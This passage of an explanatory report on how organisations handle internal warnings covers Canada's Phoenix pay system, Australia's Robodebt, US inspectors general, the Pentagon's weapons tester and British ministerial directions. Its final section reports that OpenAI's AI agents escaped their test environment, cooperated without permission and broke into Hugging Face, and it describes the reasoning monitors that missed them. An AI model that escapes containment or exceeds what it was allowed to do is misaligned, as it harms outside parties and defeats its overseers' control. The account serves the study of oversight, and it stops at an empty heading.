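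The 460 pay advisers at the Miramichi office were also handling fewer files than planned. Each was supposed to handle 200 employees' files before Phoenix arrived and 400 afterwards, but in July 2015 the department knew that they could manage only about 150. The executives neither hired more advisers nor lowered the target, so the plan now depended on Phoenix making each adviser about 2.7 times as productive.

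### Who warned about Phoenix, and who heard

Departments reported problems on the checklists they had to complete before the launch. In January 2016, some warned that errors in transferred data meant hundreds of employees might be paid incorrectly or not at all. Public Services and Procurement Canada summarized the checklists in charts and rated the departments as ready in the February charts. It could not explain to the auditors how it had calculated some of the ratings.

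Fourteen departments and agencies, including some of the largest, also raised serious concerns just before a meeting of more than 30 deputy ministers and their associates on 29 January. At the meeting, the executives and their colleagues said they had solved the problems or had procedures to deal with them. The deputy ministers were responsible for paying their own staff correctly, but this committee only shared information and gave advice. It could not formally challenge what it heard or postpone the launch.

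Two outside firms reviewed the project in its last months. The Treasury Board's secretariat hired one of them, Gartner, after hearing departments' concerns. On 11 February, 13 days before the launch, Gartner reported a critical risk that Phoenix would not pay people accurately and on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple payrolls and running the old system alongside the new one. The secretariat sent the report to Public Services and Procurement Canada before the launch, but the executives did not consider its findings.

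The other review, by S.i. Systems, was supposed to be independent. But the Phoenix executives had authority over the reviewers, helped write their questions and approved the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. S.i. Systems concluded that Phoenix was ready, even though it had found untested contingency plans and unresolved security risks.

The project had 11 oversight committees, but they all depended on the same three executives. Ten had a chair who was one of the executives or reported to one. The eleventh was made up of outside advisers, and the executives passed its advice on to the deputy minister.

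The department's internal auditors should have been the exception, because they had a sound reporting line to the deputy minister. Departmental files show plans for four internal audits of Phoenix, but the auditors carried out none of them and so sent the deputy minister no findings.

On 18 February, the executives told the deputy minister that everything was ready. They did not mention Gartner's findings or the other serious problems they knew about. The first 34 departments switched to Phoenix six days later. The project's formal documents made the executives responsible for the decision to launch, but there is no record of anyone making that decision. On one payday in April 2017, a year after the launch, about half of all employees had an error in their pay. By June, the government's overpayments and underpayments to employees totalled more than C$520 million.

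The Auditor General doubted whether the executives had understood how serious the problems were. They may have left the problems out of the briefing because they sincerely believed they had them under control. The deputy minister was as uninformed as if the executives had hidden the problems, but the difference matters when choosing a remedy. Punishing dishonesty does not stop managers from leaving out problems they wrongly believe are under control, whereas an independent report to the deputy minister helps in either case.

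A better-informed deputy minister might still have proceeded with Phoenix. The executives warned that a delay would require more money and that there were too few pay advisers to keep the old system running. The government had planned to eliminate about 1,200 pay positions in departments, which made the programme harder to stop as it advanced. The same warning would have been much easier to act on in June 2015, when the pilot did not go ahead. But Gartner was proposing a smaller start rather than abandoning Phoenix, and even in February that would have exposed fewer people to the errors.

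### Robodebt: legal advice that Cabinet did not see

The executives in Canada may not have understood what they were leaving out, but investigators in Australia found that officials had deliberately misled other parts of the government.

From 2015, the Department of Human Services used a scheme now known as Robodebt to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while receiving benefits. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to prove they had not under-reported their earnings or face a demand for repayment.

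Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the second half. She truthfully reported no earnings for those 13 fortnights. Her average income over the whole year was A$1,000 a fortnight, so under this method she appeared to have concealed A$13,000. The error was predictable, because people on benefits often have irregular work. The method also conflicted with how social security law required officials to calculate income.

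Before Robodebt began, the Department of Social Services, which worked on the proposal with Human Services, sought advice from a government lawyer on its own initiative. According to LSJ, an Australian legal journal, the department learned in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". There is no evidence that the department passed this advice to Human Services at the time.

Human Services learned of the objection in the following months. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which the next government set up, found that Mark Withnell, a general manager there, knew of it by the time ministers considered the proposal. He was also central to drafting the text they saw. On 25 March 2015, a Cabinet committee approved the scheme, one of 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio. The papers mentioned neither averaging nor the legal difficulty, and with so many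 proposals to consider, ministers were unlikely to discover the problem themselves.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) goes further, concluding that Withnell intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the two departments were preparing the papers. Social Services held the legal advice and was the department best placed to insist that the papers include it.

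### The tribunal, the Ombudsman and the unfinished draft

People who received debt notices could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose decisions gave the government a second chance to learn that the method was wrong. But the department could lose an appeal and still use the same method on everyone else. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the tribunal's first tier rejected income averaging in numerous decisions, yet the scheme continued until 2019.

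The Royal Commission's recommendations show how few ways these rulings had of reaching senior officials or other people disputing debts. It recommended that both departments have systems for bringing significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier decisions on social security, so that someone disputing one debt could use a ruling on another.

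By the end of 2016, Robodebt had attracted wide public criticism, and in January 2017 Human Services paused it to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an investigation. This was probably the best opportunity to end the scheme early, since it was already paused and an outsider was asking whether it was lawful.

The Royal Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, did not mention the 2014 advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January. The department then produced new legal advice in favour of the scheme. According to the Royal Commission, this advice was wrong and had been influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. The Ombudsman eventually received both pieces of advice in one document, with an explanation that the earlier advice concerned a different proposal and that officials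 had since changed how they would use averaging. The Royal Commission found that this explanation was false, and that officials had deliberately withheld the original instructions to the lawyer, which would have shown it was false.

In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the scheme resumed. Because the Ombudsman was independent of both departments, neither could order the investigation to stop, but the Ombudsman still lacked the missing papers. Because of the false explanation, the investigation also provided reassurance about the scheme, which was worse for the people receiving debt notices than no investigation.

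Later, outside lawyers advised Social Services on the scheme, but their advice stayed in draft. The Royal Commission said the department should have had it finalised within three months, or documented a decision not to, with reasons. When advice stays in draft, officials who don't want to act can know what a lawyer thinks and still maintain that they have no formal advice, and no manager has to reject the warning and explain why.

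The government did not get advice from the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, until September 2019, almost five years after the first advice. He said that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law, and the government soon stopped relying on averaging alone. The delay is harder to excuse than NASA's uncertainty about the O-rings, because the government could have settled its main doubt at any time by asking the Solicitor-General.

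### The cost of Robodebt and the findings against officials

The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people, according to Jones in *Fearful and forceless*. It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020, according to The New Daily (2023). The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In her report, the Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, quoted in InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023).

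Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in 2024 not to investigate. An independent inspector then found that the anti-corruption commissioner, who had a conflict of interest involving one of the six, had not fully removed himself from that decision, as The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia's anti-corruption body fell at the first hurdle* explains. The commission agreed to have an outsider reconsider the matter and began an investigation in April 2025.

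The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading Social Services, and that Wilson had done so by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. Another of the four was an official against whom the Royal Commission had made a finding similar to the one against Wilson. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions to its investigators were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

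The findings came nine years after Wilson's meeting with the Ombudsman's staff. An official deciding whether to withhold a document would have had little reason to fear consequences so distant and uncertain. Rules that make documents hard to withhold are more promising.

The Royal Commission recommended several changes. Any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a new law should be attached when the proposal goes to other agencies and to Cabinet. An official willing to mislead colleagues could leave out this attachment too, so the proposal should also state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal service, has reviewed the advice and agrees with it. Department heads should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, who should keep a log of communications and have a further power to obtain information. The Australian Government Solicitor should also help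 choose each department's chief lawyer, which would make that lawyer's career depend a little less on the department.

The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission considered that the recommendations on budget papers and the Ombudsman had since taken effect and should be enough to prevent a repeat.

### Filtered, powerless or off the record

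Phoenix is the clearest case of managers filtering a warning about their own project. Departments and Gartner had described the danger, but executives whose budget and schedule were at stake did not pass these findings on to the deputy minister. He needed a report that did not go through those executives, either from an internal audit or through a rule that Gartner's findings go directly to him.

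Warnings got through more often at HealthCare.gov, but they reached nobody who both had clear power to stop the launch and saw using it as part of the job. The Administrator comes closest to an exception, and her agency's failure to act also looks like the deaf effect. But the White House had publicly committed to the date, and people throughout the project treated it as settled. The Australian tribunal is a clearer example of missing authority, because it had no doubt that averaging was wrong but could decide only the cases in front of it. Somebody has to have the authority to postpone the launch and know that the decision is theirs, because more or better reports do not solve this problem.

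Robodebt's officials kept the warning out of the formal record by omitting it from the Cabinet papers, leaving later advice in draft and giving the Ombudsman a false account of the original warning. The people who then approved or cleared the scheme had the authority to do so but lacked the facts they needed. They needed the original documents and a way to find out if any were missing.

A remedy for one of these failures can be useless against another. If the Ombudsman had been able to halt Robodebt in April 2017, the scheme would probably have resumed, because the Ombudsman had just concluded that it was lawful. A rule requiring staff to put their concerns in writing would have added little at CMS, which already had 18 documents raising concerns. A stronger committee of deputy ministers could have postponed Phoenix's launch, but its members would first have needed a reason to disbelieve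 the executives who told them that the problems were under control.

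## Watchdogs with a second master: inspectors general, Pentagon testers and British accounting officers

The officials who ran Phoenix and Robodebt could control what their superiors learned because nearly every report passed through them. Some governments try to prevent this by making reviewers answer to the legislature too. Reviewers at AI companies don't have this second reporting line. In the United States, inspectors general audit federal agencies and a Pentagon director oversees the testing of new weapons, and both report to Congress as well as to the head of their organisation. In Britain, a department's most senior official answers to Parliament for its spending and can require a minister who overrules them to do so in writing.

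### The Inspector General Act

An inspector general leads a team of auditors and investigators inside a US federal agency. In 1976, a House committee found serious weaknesses in the audit units of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. It recommended putting them under one official who would report directly to the Secretary and run no programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Congress created that post and in 1978 passed the Inspector General Act, which added twelve more. A Senate committee explained that auditors have an inherent conflict of interest if they work for the person whose programmes they audit. There are now 70 inspectors general. The President appoints half with the Senate's consent, and the heads of their agencies appoint the rest.

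Under the Act, an inspector general reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The head cannot forbid an audit, except in some cases for national security reasons. Inspectors general hire their own staff, can demand documents, and take complaints from employees, whose identities they must protect. They also have some protection against budget cuts, because the budget proposal sent to Congress shows both the amount an inspector general originally requested and the amount the President proposes. The inspector general can object in the proposal if the difference would seriously hinder the work.

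Every six months, the inspector general gives the agency's head a report on the office's work. The head has 30 days to send it to Congress and may add comments but not change it. If a problem is "particularly serious or flagrant", the inspector general reports it to the head immediately, and the head must send that report to Congress, unaltered, within seven days. This report is known as a seven-day letter. Unlike the executives who briefed the deputy minister on Phoenix, an agency head who receives one cannot lawfully leave anything out.

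Inspectors general can only recommend changes. Their six-monthly reports must list the recommendations that agencies have not carried out and the money these might save, and the public can search a database of these recommendations. Agencies can still leave recommendations open for years, and a long list of them is hard to interpret because some take years to carry out and others may be bad advice. Many reports also come too late to affect the decision they examine, as the HHS inspector general's study of HealthCare.gov did.

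The President can remove the inspectors general he appoints, and only two of the 70 have fixed terms. According to The Washington Times (2025), President Trump dismissed two of them in 2020 because he had lost confidence in them, and rebuffed Congress when it asked for fuller reasons. Congress changed the law in 2022. The President can still remove an inspector general, but must tell both houses 30 days beforehand and give "detailed and case-specific reasons", as the law is quoted by Law & Crime. The amendments also made it harder to put an inspector general on leave and limited temporary replacements to people who already work in the field.

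### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed 18 inspectors general, by the Congressional Research Service's count. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, they learned of it from two-sentence e-mails citing "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings. Congress had received no notice. Trump told reporters that he did not know them, but that some people thought some were unfair or not doing their job.

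Eight of them sued. The Justice Department argued that the President could remove them "at any time and with no preconditions", TribLive reports, because the law states the duty to notify Congress and the power of removal in separate sentences. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes rejected this argument and found that the dismissals had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors general. She reasoned that the President could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later, so they had lost only a month's work, which was not the irreparable harm needed for such an order. She called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach", according to Government Executive (2025).

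Her reasoning shows that a notice rule can do little for the person it covers, because a court enforcing it can restore only what the notice would have given. But the rule was also meant to help Congress, which lost its chance to read the President's reasons and object before the inspectors general were removed. Another month in office would also have helped Congress if an inspector general had been about to finish an awkward report.

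The judge put off deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the President must have the power to remove his "subordinates". It is unclear how far this ruling extends. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, report that the first court to consider the question afterwards upheld removal protections for lower-ranking officers. The 2022 rule may be easier to defend than those protections, since it only delays a dismissal and requires reasons. In July 2026, eighteen months after the dismissals, Judge Reyes told both sides to prepare for a final ruling. The eight had not yet won back their jobs or been awarded any money.

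Some of the replacements were close to the people they now audit. Cheryl Mason, the new inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs, had been a senior adviser to the department's Secretary (Katz and Alms, 2026, *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*). Some offices now also have political appointees in management posts below the inspector general, which the Congressional Research Service calls a marked departure from past practice.

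Katz and Alms report that the offices in Cabinet departments also issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. But Newhouse (2026) notes in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* that the average Cabinet office had lost 19% of its staff since the end of 2024. Although the starting points differ, the figures suggest that each remaining employee produces about as many audits as before (0.85 / 0.81 ≈ 1.05). The lost staff could therefore explain the fall in audits, even if nobody has become more timid. The larger fall in investigations is harder to explain this way. These figures don't show whether auditors have softened their findings, as those in the experiment by Norman and colleagues did.

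The administration also hindered inspectors general without dismissing anyone. In September 2025, White House budget officials withheld money from the council that coordinates their work. The council closed for over a month, which took down the public database and several offices' websites, including the online forms employees could use to report fraud and waste.

The future of these offices was still in dispute in November 2026. Many posts were vacant that year, and in July House Republicans had proposed abolishing the council. *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs* (Lerner, 2026) describes inspectors general as caught between the executive branch's priorities and their legal independence.

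GAO's general counsel once argued that auditors become more independent the further their appointing authority is from the agency they audit. This explains why an inspector general appointed by the President may stand up to a Cabinet secretary, but the appointment offers no protection against the President, who was able to dismiss 18 inspectors general in one night. The Postal Service's inspector general is much harder to remove, because at least ten officials from two bodies must agree in writing and there must be a cause such as neglect of duty. After *Slaughter*, it is uncertain how many such arrangements Congress can still create.

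### The Pentagon's weapons tester

Until the 1980s, the US armed services largely judged their own tests of the weapons they wanted to buy. Members of Congress suspected that the services made the tests too easy and reported mostly the good results. So in 1983, Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, despite opposition from the Pentagon. In an operational test, ordinary troops use a weapon under conditions as close to combat as possible.

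The Director is a civilian whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. He reports to the Secretary of Defense, and the law allows him to give the Secretary his views directly, without anyone else's approval. His annual report goes to the Secretary and Congress, and the Secretary may comment on it. If the President removes the Director, the President must tell Congress why.

The Director's work is also tied to the decision to put a major weapon into full production. The services cannot begin operational tests of the weapon until he approves the plan. Before full production, he must tell the Secretary and Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective (it does its job in combat) and suitable (it is also reliable enough for troops to keep it working). He can hold up a programme until the services have tested the weapon properly, but he has no authority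 to stop the Secretary from buying one that fails.

### Sergeant York and the Littoral Combat Ship

The new office had an early success with the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis. The Army wanted more than 600 to protect its tanks from helicopters and aircraft. The first Director, John Krings, took office in 1985 and evaluated that year's tests. He found that the gun did not protect friendly forces effectively in simulated combat and was out of action too often. In August 1985, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the gun. He said it was not enough of an improvement to justify the remaining cost.

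Krings did not achieve this alone. Newspapers and members of Congress had long been attacking the gun, and Weinberger could expect to save billions of dollars by cancelling it. But the Army still supported the gun, and without Krings, Weinberger would have had to rely on the Army's assessment of the results.

The office had less influence over the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters. For years, the office warned in its reports that both versions of the ship were unreliable and unlikely to survive high-intensity combat. Navy leaders knew this. They had chosen a lower standard of protection than for larger warships to keep the ship cheap and fast, so they partly disagreed with the Director about what the ship was for.

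The warnings had some effect. In 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel cut the planned fleet from 52 to 32, partly because he doubted that the ships could survive against a capable enemy. But the Navy ended up with 35. For the 2019 fiscal year, it asked for one ship and Congress paid for three, which kept the shipyards in Wisconsin and Alabama busy. The Navy began retiring the ships in 2021, and USS Sioux City left service in 2023 after less than five years.

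Congress had received the Director's warnings year after year. But members with a shipyard in their state had their own reasons to keep buying the ships, so Congress was in some ways keener on the programme than the executive was. Reporting to a legislature helps when its interests differ from the executive's. They often differ over waste, but much less often over jobs.

### Half the staff

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and stop using contractors for support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and that this work was slowing the delivery of weapons to the troops. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

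This argument has some merit, since the services have their own test organisations and a second team that repeats their work can waste time. But Congress created the office because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons, so it intended some duplication. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that the smaller office might be unable to provide adequate oversight.

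The Director kept all his legal powers, including direct access to the Secretary and the duty to report to Congress. But his office now has fewer than one person for every four of the more than 200 programmes it oversees. Like NASA's head of safety during Columbia's last flight, he may have access to top leaders but little analysis to give them. The President must give Congress notice and case-specific reasons before removing an inspector general, but no law required Hegseth to do either before halving the Director's staff. A Secretary may find it easier to take away an inconvenient reviewer's analysts than to dismiss the reviewer.

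### The accounting officer's letter

A British accounting officer, usually the permanent secretary (a department's most senior civil servant), is personally responsible to Parliament for how the department spends its money. Under the Treasury's four tests, spending must be within the law and the department's authority (regularity), meet the standards Parliament expects (propriety), offer value for money, and be possible to carry out as planned (feasibility).

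If an accounting officer thinks a minister's spending plan would fail one of these tests, the official must first tell the minister. If the minister insists, the official asks in writing for a ministerial direction, a written order to go ahead. Once the minister gives it, the official must obey and is no longer answerable for the decision. The papers go to the Treasury and the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office and normally passes them to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Departments now generally publish directions soon after ministers give them.

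A direction imposes almost nothing on the minister beyond a duty to answer. The official cannot stop the spending, but the minister has to sign a letter authorising it, knowing that auditors and members of parliament will read it. This makes it harder for him to blame the civil service if the spending goes wrong.

The letter can also matter years later. In 1991, the head of Britain's overseas aid department, Tim Lankester, objected that a dam at Pergau in Malaysia was a bad use of aid money, and ministers directed him to go ahead. The National Audit Office reported on the project in 1993. A campaign group took the government to court, and in 1994 the court ruled that the decision to spend £234 million on the dam was unlawful. By then the dam was well under way, so the objection mainly helped others hold ministers to account.

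A minister who is proud of a policy may not mind taking formal responsibility for it. In April 2022, the permanent secretary at the Home Office, Matthew Rycroft, said he lacked evidence that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would deter enough people from crossing the Channel to be value for money. Priti Patel, the Home Secretary, directed him to proceed, and their letters became public within days. The government pursued the policy for two more years, during which four people went to Rwanda, all voluntarily. The next government scrapped it in July 2024 and put the cost at £700 million.

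### Kids Company

Kids Company was a London charity for vulnerable children, founded in 1996 by Camila Batmanghelidjh, whom several prime ministers supported. The National Audit Office later found that central government had given the charity at least £42 million. It also found that the charity had repeatedly run short of money and warned of what would happen to the children if it closed. Ministers funded the charity despite officials' concerns.

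In spring 2015, the Cabinet Office gave the charity Kids Company a grant of about £4.3 million for the year. By June, the charity was asking for another £3 million to pay for a reorganisation that would make it smaller and cheaper to run. Richard Heaton, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, was not satisfied that this would be value for money, given how the charity had handled earlier grants, so he asked for a direction.

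Two ministers, Matthew Hancock and Oliver Letwin, gave the direction within days. They thought the plan deserved a chance, because a sudden closure could harm the children who depended on the charity. The grant came with conditions, including that Batmanghelidjh step down as chief executive. The Cabinet Office paid the money on 30 July. The same day, news broke that the police were investigating allegations of abuse connected with the charity, and donors withdrew. Kids Company closed on 5 August.

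The evidence that Heaton was right is less clear than the closure suggests. The police ended their investigation in early 2016 without finding evidence of crimes. In 2021, a High Court judge refused to ban Batmanghelidjh and the trustees from running companies, and thought that the reorganisation might well have succeeded without the allegations. The charity's regulator nevertheless found in 2022 that there had been mismanagement. Heaton's doubts about the charity's finances were well founded, but it finally closed because of the allegations, which he and the ministers had not been arguing about.

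The ministers' choice was also not absurd given what they knew in June. Suppose, to invent a figure, that a sudden closure would cost the public £10 million in emergency help for the children. The grant would then be worth paying if it reduced the chance of closure by more than 30 percentage points. After years of repeated rescues, an official could reasonably doubt that it would, while a minister who had just obtained a new plan and a change of leadership could reasonably disagree. A direction leaves this judgement to the minister, who is elected to make it, and records it under his name.

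The direction did not save the £3 million, but it made the decision unusually easy to investigate. The letters became public in early July, before the money had gone out, so when the closure came it was already clear who had known what. By contrast, auditors found no record of anyone deciding to launch Phoenix. Heaton did not suffer for his objection, and became permanent secretary of the Ministry of Justice that summer.

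The procedure would have been more useful several grants earlier. Accounting officers work with their ministers every day, and asking for a direction makes their disagreement public. The National Audit Office reported in 2016 that accounting officers seemed to lack the confidence to challenge ministers. Some objections will have worked in private, because a minister may change his mind on learning that he would have to sign a direction. No direction is issued in those cases, so the number of directions does not show how well the system works.

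### What each arrangement gives a warning

All three arrangements send warnings to people outside the executive, but at different times. The Director's report must arrive before full production, and an accounting officer must ask for a direction before the department commits the money. An inspector general can examine a programme at any time, but no decision has to wait for the result. If the decision is irreversible, such as a launch, a report that arrives afterwards can help protect only later crews.

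Apart from special cases such as the Postal Service's, inspectors general have the strongest written protection from dismissal of the three, though the events of 2025 show how weak it is. The Pentagon's testing director has similar but weaker protection. A British permanent secretary has no legal right to have Parliament notified of their dismissal. In September 2022, a new Chancellor dismissed the Treasury's permanent secretary, Tom Scholar, within days of taking office. But an accounting officer who asks for a ministerial direction is protected from blame, which may matter more to officials worried about a later inquiry than about losing their jobs.

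Only the British procedure requires a particular person to overrule the warning in writing. The Navy bought ships that the Director thought unlikely to survive a serious war, but no one had to sign a statement saying they had read the finding and why they were proceeding. Congress could add such a rule without giving the Director the power to stop a programme. The rule would cost little and, unlike a large staff, would be hard for a Secretary to cut.

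These features also help with different failures. A direction works only if the senior official knows about the problem, so it could not have helped Phoenix's deputy minister, who did not know. An inspector general with access to the files might have found Gartner's report. By contrast, auditors could have told Hancock and Letwin little that was not already in Heaton's letter.

### Do watchdogs make officials timid?

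Critics of such watchdogs argue that they make officials too cautious. A manager who expects an auditor to criticise every failed experiment will avoid experiments and spend time on records that protect her. Auditors rarely criticise managers for failing to try something useful. The relationship can also turn hostile, and managers may then stop listening, as Nuijten and colleagues warned. In 1978, the Senate committee expected tension between inspectors general and agency heads but thought the advantages far outweighed it.

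The military services have often complained that the Director's demands delay weapons. GAO examined these complaints in 2015 and found few significant disputes, with limited increases in cost and schedule. The testing office, which unlike GAO had an interest in the answer, also concluded from its own reviews that programmes were late mainly because tests had exposed faults, and seldom because of the tests themselves. Neither GAO nor the testing office could count the weapons that nobody proposed because they seemed unlikely to pass.

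A ministerial direction also limits the harm an overcautious accounting officer can do. The minister can overrule him within days, so a mistaken objection leads to a letter and a short delay. Officials can ask for a direction without being hostile to the minister. In 2020, ministers gave many directions for emergency pandemic spending because officials could not show in time that schemes would be value for money. Jim Harra, the head of the tax authority, asked for one over a scheme that subsidised restaurant meals. He was not accusing the Chancellor of anything, and the scheme opened on schedule.

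One response to the complaint has been to bring inspectors general closer to their agencies. The Congressional Research Service reports that executive branch leaders have recently moved to involve them more in carrying out programmes. An inspector general who helps design a payment system may well prevent fraud that an audit would have found two years later. But if the system fails, she will have to audit her own advice, which is the conflict of interest that Congress created the post to remove.

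## OpenAI: warnings before and after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has no inspector general. Its safety reviewers' findings go to executives and, above them, to a committee of directors. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that can carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them, worked together without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two employees had complained months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its tests properly, and other staff had seen signs of trouble in May and June.

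### Who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the formal reporting line, along with the company's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a given level. Before a launch that these rules cover, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and can recommend the launch, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

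The Safety Advisory Group has direct access to the decision-maker but no authority to block decisions. Executives can decide without it, and under the framework it has no power to "filibuster". Executives also appoint its chair and members, who serve one-year terms, renewable with the executives' approval. By contrast, the director of Naval Reactors has an eight-year term.

OpenAI has partly committed itself to answering internal warnings. It promises to document the Group's recommendations and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to comply with new laws, also requires the company to record why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what could invalidate that judgment. Neither document obliges an executive to reply to an individual employee who disagrees. Employees can report suspected breaches of the safety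 framework under a separate policy, and the company promises to investigate.

The board appears to have strong formal powers. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the Safety and Security Committee could halt the release of a model. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024 but still sits on the board above it. The board dismissed him in November 2023, which was its greatest power over him. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days, which a director who wants to overrule him now will probably remember.

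The more immediate problem was that the rules required full safeguards only before a powerful model's launch, unless the model reached the highest level of danger. During development, they required only some security controls. The agents that led the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's account of the attack does not mention the Safety Advisory Group. NASA had a similar gap before the Challenger accident, when the O-ring problem stayed with the project offices.

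### Safety and research under one executive

In July 2026, soon after releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI reorganised its safety staff. According to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left and Saachi Jain temporarily replaced him. The department now reports to Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety. OpenAI kept a separate head of preparedness, who deals with the most severe risks.

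Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier, while researchers are still designing a model. The public IT programmes support his argument, because most of the warnings about HealthCare.gov and Phoenix arrived after a launch date and a budget had made them hard to act on. An executive in charge of both departments can also stop research without persuading a colleague. In August, Glaese said that teams whose training runs did not meet the new security requirements would have to pause for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

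The case against the merger is the same one the Rogers Commission made about Marshall's reliability office. If research and safety conflict, one executive now decides between them, and the people above her may never learn of the conflict. She also influences the careers of safety staff whose findings could delay her own research. Staff who help design a model may later have to judge their own advice.

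Naval Reactors combines the two responsibilities and has an excellent record, but its director is well protected from his superiors. OpenAI has announced no such protection for Glaese. Her remark in August shows that she was willing to stop research when the whole company wanted to prevent another attack, but doing so will be harder when a launch is late and nothing has gone wrong for a year.

The merger can't explain the missed warnings of May and June, because it came later.

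### Two e-mails about monitoring

In *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 29 September 2026), Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported that two employees had e-mailed top executives months before the attack. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the full article, which the Indian newspaper DT Next carried, executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures.

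This warning got further than most of those in the earlier cases. The employees noticed a gap, reported it to people who could close it, and received a reply that gave a reason. A duty to answer would have changed little unless someone outside the executives' circle had also read the answer.

The article does not name the executives or date the e-mails, and nobody has said whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee saw them. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. Brockman and Stuckey would therefore have been the obvious people to act, but this does not show that either wrote the reply.

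The reporters saw the messages, so the story rests on more than the memories of unhappy employees. The article discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster". The article does not quote him as denying the exchange.

The employees also turned out to be right about the gap. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's automated systems read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble in many training runs and in most of the staff's use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI later ran the agents' recorded activity through its improved systems, which would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before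 the agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

That result overstates how well monitoring would have worked if the two employees had got it in the spring, because OpenAI had since improved its systems using what it knew about this attack. Someone would also have had to act on an alert for it to help.

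The executives had to weigh the warning against the expense of acting on it. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced afterwards adds an estimated 20% to the computing power the monitored models use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI would have paid for this and for any delay, while much of the harm from an escaped agent would fall on other companies. The executives were in much the same position as the manager in the earlier example who bears only part of the loss from a disaster, so they could have fully believed the e-mails and still decided to carry on.

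Outside researchers who reported security flaws to OpenAI had mixed experiences. In July, researchers at the company Hacktron showed that they could break into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, another researcher's report of a serious flaw stalled in the official reporting scheme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded. OpenAI says that it acted immediately on the flaws.

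### Late May, 27 June and 5 July

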